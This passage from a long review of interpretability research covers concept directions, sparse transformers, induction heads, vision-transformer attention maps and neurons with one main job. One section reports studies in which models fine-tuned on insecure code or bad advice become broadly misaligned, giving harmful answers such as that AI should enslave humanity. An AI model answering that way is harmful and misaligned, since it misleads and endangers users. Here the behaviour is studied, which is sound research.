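| Each neuron has a single frequency | Proved for networks that square their inputs, and approximately true of ReLU networks |
| Every frequency appears | Proved for the same networks, but false for many others |
| The network computes a clock or a pizza | Outside the derivation, and disputed |
| A particular neuron has a particular frequency | Depends on the random starting weights |

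### Why concepts might lie along directions

Language is much harder to analyse than modular addition, so derivations of concept directions need a simplified model of language. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that each token has a yes-or-no value for every concept and that no two tokens have the same combination of values. "King" could be royal and male, and "queen" royal and female. A context fixes the values of some concepts but not others. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

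The language model gives each context x a vector f(x) and each token y a vector g(y), and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). It follows that

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · [g(king) − g(queen)].

Suppose gender is independent of all other concepts, and male words are twice as likely as female ones whenever the context leaves gender open. The right-hand side must then be ln 2, or about 0.69, in every such context. The same is true for "man" and "woman". The two differences, g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman), therefore have the same dot product with each of these context vectors. They can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of those vectors.

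Jiang and colleagues consider matching odds in every context too strict a requirement, so they add an argument from gradient descent. Some contexts rule out one gender. For example, the probability of "king" should be close to 0 after "She inherited the throne and became". Softmax never gives exactly 0, so training keeps increasing the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" along a direction that separates female contexts from male ones. It does the same for "woman" and "man". This shared part grows until the initial differences between the two pairs hardly matter.

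For example, suppose the two differences start out perpendicular, each with length 1, and training adds the same vector of length t to both, perpendicular to each. The cosine similarity between the two differences becomes t² / (t² + 1), which is 0.5 for t = 1, 0.9 for t = 3 and 0.99 for t = 10.

The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem in the limit of infinite training. If the context vectors are also trained, and all vectors start perpendicular to each other and equal in length, the differences between context vectors align with the differences between token vectors.

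Jiang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 1, both within each kind of vector and between the two kinds. Directions also formed when some contexts were missing, when the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were concepts, and when the model was trained with Adam instead of gradient descent.

In the language model LLaMA-2, the agreement was only partial. Differences between token vectors were more similar within a concept than between concepts, and nearly perpendicular for different concepts. The average difference between the vectors for French and Spanish versions of the same sentence also aligned better with the French-Spanish difference between tokens than with the differences for unrelated concepts. But the similarities were much lower than in the artificial data. Jiang and colleagues attribute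 this to the complexity of language and suggest that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

The most important simplification is that the model has no layers. Each context has its own freely adjustable vector, so the derivation concerns the vectors that directly produce the output. It doesn't directly apply to activations from middle layers, which probes and sparse autoencoders often read. It is also harder to apply to truth, a property of a whole statement, than to gender, which often distinguishes two tokens.

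### Geometry from word counts

Other researchers derive the arrangement of word vectors from how often words occur together. Models such as word2vec learn one vector per word. Karkada and colleagues (2025) showed that these models learn the main patterns, or top eigenvectors, of a table that records how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. The geometry of the vectors can therefore be calculated from the text alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on this result.

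For example, suppose how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Then the patterns in the co-occurrence table are waves around the year, and the two strongest place the months on a circle. This happens because the data has a cyclic symmetry, as in modular addition.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses similar mathematics to explain why "king" minus "queen" resembles "man" minus "woman". In its model, each word is a combination of d yes-or-no attributes. The analogies are almost perfect if each attribute affects word pairs weakly and about equally, and the word vectors have at most d + 1 dimensions.

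We can see why with these four words and two attributes, gender and royalty. Suppose the table's entry for two words is the product of two factors, one for each attribute. Each factor is 1.25 if the words have the same value for that attribute and 0.75 if they don't. Vectors that reproduce the table exactly need four coordinates, for a constant, gender, royalty, and the combination of gender and royalty. "King" minus "queen" is then (0, 1, 0, 0.5) and "man" minus "woman" is (0, 1, 0, −0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The two differences are identical without the fourth coordinate. With factors of 1.04 and 0.96, the similarity is 0.92 even when all four coordinates are kept.

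*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this approach to categories within categories, such as dogs within mammals. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of such categories, and assumes that how often two words occur together depends on the distance between them in that tree. In real text, co-occurrence falls quickly with distance on average. The theory leaves out how much individual pairs depart from that average.

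These derivations predict how the directions are arranged, which makes them more specific than the claim that concepts lie along directions. But their exact results are for models with one fixed vector per word. In a transformer, a word's activations also depend on the context, and none of these theories explains why a direction for truth might reverse during a conversation.

### Building clarity in during training

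Robust training builds structure into a network's gradients, as Srinivas recommends. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., OpenAI, 2025) does something similar for circuits.

After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The researchers imposed the sparsity, but what the remaining neurons represent is still emergent because nobody specified it.

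The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit that predicts whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark had nine connections. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

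Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given number of weights, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones in ability.

The researchers therefore also trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed how the sparse model represented the quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

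### Could the clarity be only an appearance?

Imposing sparsity might make a network look simpler without making it easier to understand. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of connections in a circuit, which is close to what the training restricts. They also chose the three circuits they studied in detail because they seemed simple. In more complex circuits, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues test a circuit by holding the rest of the network at its average activity, and they acknowledge that this isn't a perfect test of whether the circuit reflects the model's computation.

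Better evidence comes from failures that researchers predicted from a circuit. One circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should weaken the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to make errors, as expected from the circuit.

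In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of selected circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They also restored it only where the rule didn't apply, which should repair very little.

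For example, suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, which undoes 80% of the increase. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the error to 2.009, which undoes 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its rule applies to no more than half of the text.

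The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that reliably passed on average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
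| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models of simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to interpret. But most of the remaining weights failed, even in the sparse models. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the model's predictions passed. Testing a description on the text that inspired it can be misleading, since 12% of Pythia's weights passed that test (first column) and almost none passed the strictest one.

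A rule that passes the test shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation. The new text also came from the same source as the original, so it is unclear whether the rules would hold on other kinds of text.

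## How do four well-known properties fare when every test is applied?

Researchers rely on or worry about all four of these emergent properties: induction heads, object outlines in attention maps, broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, and neurons with one main function. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. Induction heads are the best explained, but researchers still disagree about how much of a network's behavior they account for.

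### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence using the output of a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model reads "Ana likes figs. Ana" and has to predict the next token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Ana | likes | figs | . | Ana |
| Record added by the earlier head | none | after "Ana" | after "likes" | after "figs" | after "." |

At each position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and adds a record of it to the residual stream. At position 5, where the current token is "Ana", the induction head attends to position 2 because the record there matches, and it raises the probability of the token at that position, "likes". Without the earlier head, nothing at position 2 would show that "Ana" came just before.

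To find induction heads, researchers give a model a string of random tokens repeated twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. If the string has 50 tokens, the 25th token of the second copy is at position 75. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the right token 1/75 of it, about 1.3%, while a strong induction head gives it most of its attention. Random tokens are also a demanding change of inputs, because they contain no grammar or familiar phrases that the head could use instead. However, the test shows only what a head can do, and the same head may have other functions on ordinary text.

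According to Trott, researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar points in training. There is less evidence from repeated seeds. Trott's 36 runs measured attention to the previous token, which is what the earlier head in the circuit does, and Wang and Murfet trained only four models on each version of their data. Finding the heads in many models suggests that they don't depend on one training recipe, but it doesn't show how often a given recipe produces them.

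The explanation from the objective has survived several experiments. The heads almost entirely failed to form when repeated phrases didn't count towards the loss, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the role of the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. They replaced each key kⱼ with a mixture of two neighbouring keys,

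k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key for "likes" then already contains information about "Ana", so the induction head doesn't need an earlier head. As the explanation implies, one-layer models now showed the abrupt improvement that normally requires two layers, and two-layer models showed it sooner.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the improvement is abrupt. They trained a small transformer to label pictures from examples and held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training. This let them separate three parts of the circuit: passing on the previous token, matching it to the current one, and copying the answer. Each part helps little until the others work, so the improvement comes late and suddenly.

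### How much in-context learning do they explain?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to do better on later parts, without changing its weights. In a 2022 Anthropic study, Olsson and colleagues explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the primary mechanism behind it. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a fall from 3.0 to 2.6 gives a score of −0.4. The score improved abruptly when the heads formed. In small models with only attention layers, ablating the heads removed most of the in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mainly that the two changes coincided.

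Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured accuracy on tasks that the prompt explains through a few examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarises the task. For example, adding such an output to a run without examples can make the model give the opposite of a word. In 12 language models, ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads belong to both groups. Ablating only the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced the larger models' accuracy little more than ablating random heads did.

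Part of this disagreement arises because the two measures test different abilities. Copying a name from 400 tokens earlier lowers the loss on late tokens, but it doesn't help a model work out that it should give opposites. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads may therefore have helped produce an ability that no longer depends on them in the finished model.

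A third study, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Models with the token-copying heads ablated tended to paraphrase text they should have repeated exactly. There is therefore good evidence that induction heads copy repeated sequences, but whether they account for most in-context learning depends on the model and the definition used.

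### Object outlines in attention maps

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a class token, which collects information about the whole picture. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained such networks without labels, using a method called DINO. Two networks receive different crops of the same picture. Training adjusts the first network so that its output matches the second's, and the second network's weights are a running average of the first's.

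This objective has no term for objects or their edges, yet in the last layer, attention from the class token tends to cover the main object in the picture. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of a head's attention and used the Jaccard index to compare them with outlines drawn by people.

| Network, all with the same architecture | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.22 |
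| Trained to classify labelled pictures | 0.27 |
| DINO | 0.46 |

The random network rules out the architecture or the photographs alone as the source of the outlines. The classifier is an equally useful control, because it also learned to recognise objects but hardly outlines them. An index of 0.46 is still far from a complete outline.

The obvious explanation is that an object is what different crops of a photograph have in common. DINO's training includes many small crops, but when Caron and colleagues left them out, the index fell only to 0.45. Three other methods that train a network on altered versions of the same picture scored 0.46 to 0.48, so the outlines don't depend on the details of DINO. The basic explanation could still be right, because two large crops of a photograph also share their main object, but nobody has derived the outlines from it. A more direct test would keep the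 background the same in both versions of a picture and change the object. If the explanation is right, attention should then move to the background.

### What happened in larger models

DINO's successor, DINOv2, was better at most tasks, but its attention maps were worse. Bright spots appeared in empty parts of images, such as the sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to about 2% of the patch tokens, whose activation vectors were roughly ten times as long as normal. The spots therefore reflected something in the network, not a fault in how researchers drew the maps.

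These tokens had lost information about their own patch and gained information about the whole picture. A probe could identify a patch's position from its token 42% of the time for normal tokens, but only 23% of the time for unusual ones. When the researchers classified the whole picture from a single patch token, accuracy was 69% with unusual tokens and 66% with normal ones. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks reuse patches with little content as storage. When they trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture, the spots disappeared.

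When an algorithm used each network's features to locate objects, registers raised the success rate for DINOv2 from 35% to 55%, still below the original DINO's 62%. Registers slightly lowered the rate for OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, from 39% to 37%.

The spots appeared only in the larger models and only after about a third of training. Retraining a small DINO would therefore not have revealed them, however many seeds researchers used. The unusual tokens also appeared in OpenCLIP and in a classifier trained with labels, so they aren't specific to one training objective. None of these results measures how much the outlines or the spots vary between runs that differ only in their seed.

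*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Nick Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the very long vectors to a more specific cause, a small set of neurons. Moving these neurons' high activations from the patches to an extra, untrained token made the maps clean without retraining. This identifies the mechanism in the trained network but doesn't explain why training produces those neurons.

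Clean maps can also mislead. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features in large ViTs*, found that large models with registers draw much of their information about the whole image from the registers. A map of attention to the patches therefore omits much of what the class token uses. A reader can still use the map to find the object, but could be mistaken in using it to explain the model's answer.

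The latest version, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), has registers and up to 7 billion parameters, and its developers faced a further problem. During long training, the model kept getting better at classifying whole pictures while its patch features got worse at separating objects. They added a penalty, called Gram anchoring, that compares the patches' current similarities with those at an earlier checkpoint:

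penalty = ‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖².

Each row of X is the current vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and G holds the earlier vectors. Suppose the similarity of a dog's ear to its paw falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the similarity of the ear to the grass rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Each pair appears twice in the table of similarities, so the penalty is 2 × (0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.26. The penalty depends only on the similarities, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change it.

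The penalty repaired the features, but it also made the relations between patches part of the training objective, so in DINOv3 they are no longer purely emergent. The developers had found that the original objective rewarded these relations early in training but didn't preserve them.

### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without warning the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humanity. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were harmful, while none of the original model's were.

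In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so the cause is not fine-tuning on code in general. In another, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user in the examples had asked for it for a lesson on security. The effect did not appear there either, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

The measurement is less reliable than these controls. Another language model graded the answers, and some fine-tuned models produced many answers that made no sense. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced this problem in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. 99% of their models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% for an earlier open model trained on insecure code, and up to 40% were misaligned. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama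 and Gemma families, even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

The rate varies between runs, models and sets of questions. GPT-4o's rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that Betley and colleagues chose in advance, compared with 20% on the smaller set. An average over runs could hide a split between harmless models and very harmful ones, just as it could hide a split among the transformers that learned addition.

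### A direction shared by different fine-tunes

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common cause inside fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B. They took one misaligned copy and subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The result is a direction v. To remove it from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along v:

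h′ = h − (h · v)v, with v scaled to length 1.

For example, removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives h′ = (0, 4). Removing the direction sharply reduced misaligned answers in the copy it came from and in copies fine-tuned on different harmful data. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers.

All these copies came from one pretrained network, so they are not independent trials of pre-training. The direction may have existed before fine-tuning, with each harmful dataset only making the model use it more. In support of this possibility, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models, including misaligned ones, with the same neuron in the base model and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. The behaviour also appeared in three model families,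 which is better evidence that pre-training usually provides something like this direction. However, directions in different families have no common coordinates, so researchers can't compare them in the same way.

Why should a model learn to be harmful in general when the data only require bad medical advice? Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, first showed that a narrow solution exists. They fine-tuned with the loss

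prediction error on bad medical advice + β × KL on other topics,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and β is the weight of this penalty. The result was a model that gave bad medical advice and remained aligned elsewhere.

For a given size of change to the model, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow one, and its loss rose less when the researchers added noise to the solution. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the general one. The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text, which suggests that pre-training had already made the concept useful.

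This is a stronger explanation than the usual appeal to simplicity, because the researchers measured efficiency and stability without referring to which solution training had produced. They also changed the objective and got the narrow solution. But the explanation came after the discovery, and experts in a survey had failed to predict the effect. The explanation also takes the pretrained network as given. Testing why the general solution is more efficient would require changing the pre-training data and checking whether the narrow solution becomes more efficient instead.

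### Small circuits made of neurons

The claim that neurons have one main job combines several claims that need different evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a few neurons can account for a behaviour. They used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". Their measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They held all the neurons outside a candidate circuit at their average activity and calculated

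faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with no neurons active) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons active).

"Active" here means free to vary with the input. If m is 3.8 for the circuit, 4.0 for the full model and 0.5 with no neurons active, the faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit's neurons held at their average values and everything else active, so a good circuit has a completeness near 0.

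About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, which was as few as with SAE features. The result depended on two choices of method. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of each feedforward layer's output instead of its neurons, circuits were about 100 times as large. They attribute this to the nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, which is the argument for a privileged basis. Circuits of neurons were also still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features when the researchers used Integrated Gradients, a common way of estimating each unit's importance. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on the input in question. They still tested the circuits on the original model.

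The test was in-distribution, because its sentences were new but followed the same four templates as the sentences used to find the circuits. It used 40 held-out pairs for each template. A small circuit could also consist of neurons that nobody understands. The evidence on this point comes from a second task, in which the model works out a state from a city and then names the state's capital. The researchers found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changed the answer by steering them.

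### What counts as one job?

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's positive and negative values count separately. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the older model GPT-2 XL. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

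The main problem is the definition of a single meaning rather than the sample size, since 500 neurons give a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata himself notes that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalisation, because each new use grows out of the previous one, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count three meanings. Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, thinks several of its examples still have more than one.

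Testing a label on other inputs can make such disputes less subjective. Cammarata now describes the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V-shaped outlines. A broad enough label can cover any two things, so covering cats and cars is weak evidence for this one. But the label implies that the neuron should also respond to other pointed shapes and not to round ones. It does respond to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activity.

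Tigges and colleagues applied stricter tests of this kind to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They wrote a description of each neuron and used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When they ablated a neuron, putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions hold on new inputs, because nobody had chosen them to fit those texts. It doesn't show that a neuron stays inactive on everything its description leaves out.

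These results concern strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the strong ones account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text. Anyone building a monitor for rare events would need to check whether this also holds for those events.

Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. A low rate of mixed outputs therefore doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%.

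The architecture explains part of the output result. A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its output can change only in size and sign. The emergent part is that the vector has a single recognisable meaning. Shone and Dunlap read that meaning with the Jacobian lens. As thezvi explains in *No Space Like J-Space*, the lens calculates the average effect of a change in the residual stream on the model's later outputs. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them, which makes it less likely that the meaning comes from how the lens reads one particular layer.

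### Which tests are missing for neurons?

The artefact controls should include random directions, because a person or a language model can often find a common theme in any set of passages. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline. A network with random weights would be another useful control, because SAE features scored well even on such networks.

For language models, the evidence comes from released networks, each produced by a single training run. Finding clear neurons in several model families suggests that such neurons are common, but individual neurons may not reappear when a model is retrained, since only 1 to 4% of GPT-2's neurons had close counterparts under other seeds. Both results could be true if each run divides the same material into clear units in its own way. A researcher could then expect to understand a retrained model's neurons but would have to label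 them again. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures.

The best evidence about causes comes from Cammarata's image models, in which improving only the architecture made the last layer readable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This counts against the older explanation, superposition, which holds that a network packs unrelated concepts together when it runs out of neurons. Cammarata's evidence comes from following individual neurons through training as well as from finished networks. But he calls his account a working hypothesis, and no one has yet tested it with experiments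 like those that prevented induction heads from forming.

Neurons can be useful before these questions have answers. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model worked about as well as using trained methods.

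| Property | Artefact controls | New seeds | New inputs | Explanation from the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Clear on random repeated tokens | Found in many models; few counts over seeds | Copying holds on random text; wider role disputed | Strong: changes to data and architecture had the expected effects |
| Object outlines in attention maps | Far better than random or label-trained networks | Recur across training methods; rate over seeds unknown | Hold on other photographs; degrade in larger models | Plausible, not derived |
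| Broad misalignment | Absent after harmless fine-tuning | Recurs at varying rates; runs often share a pretrained network | Extends to unrelated topics; rate depends on the questions | Partly tested: the general solution is cheaper and more stable, but why is open |
| Neurons with one main job | Partial; depends on what counts as one job | Missing for language models | Descriptions work on newly written text; rare cases open | Partial: best evidence from image models |
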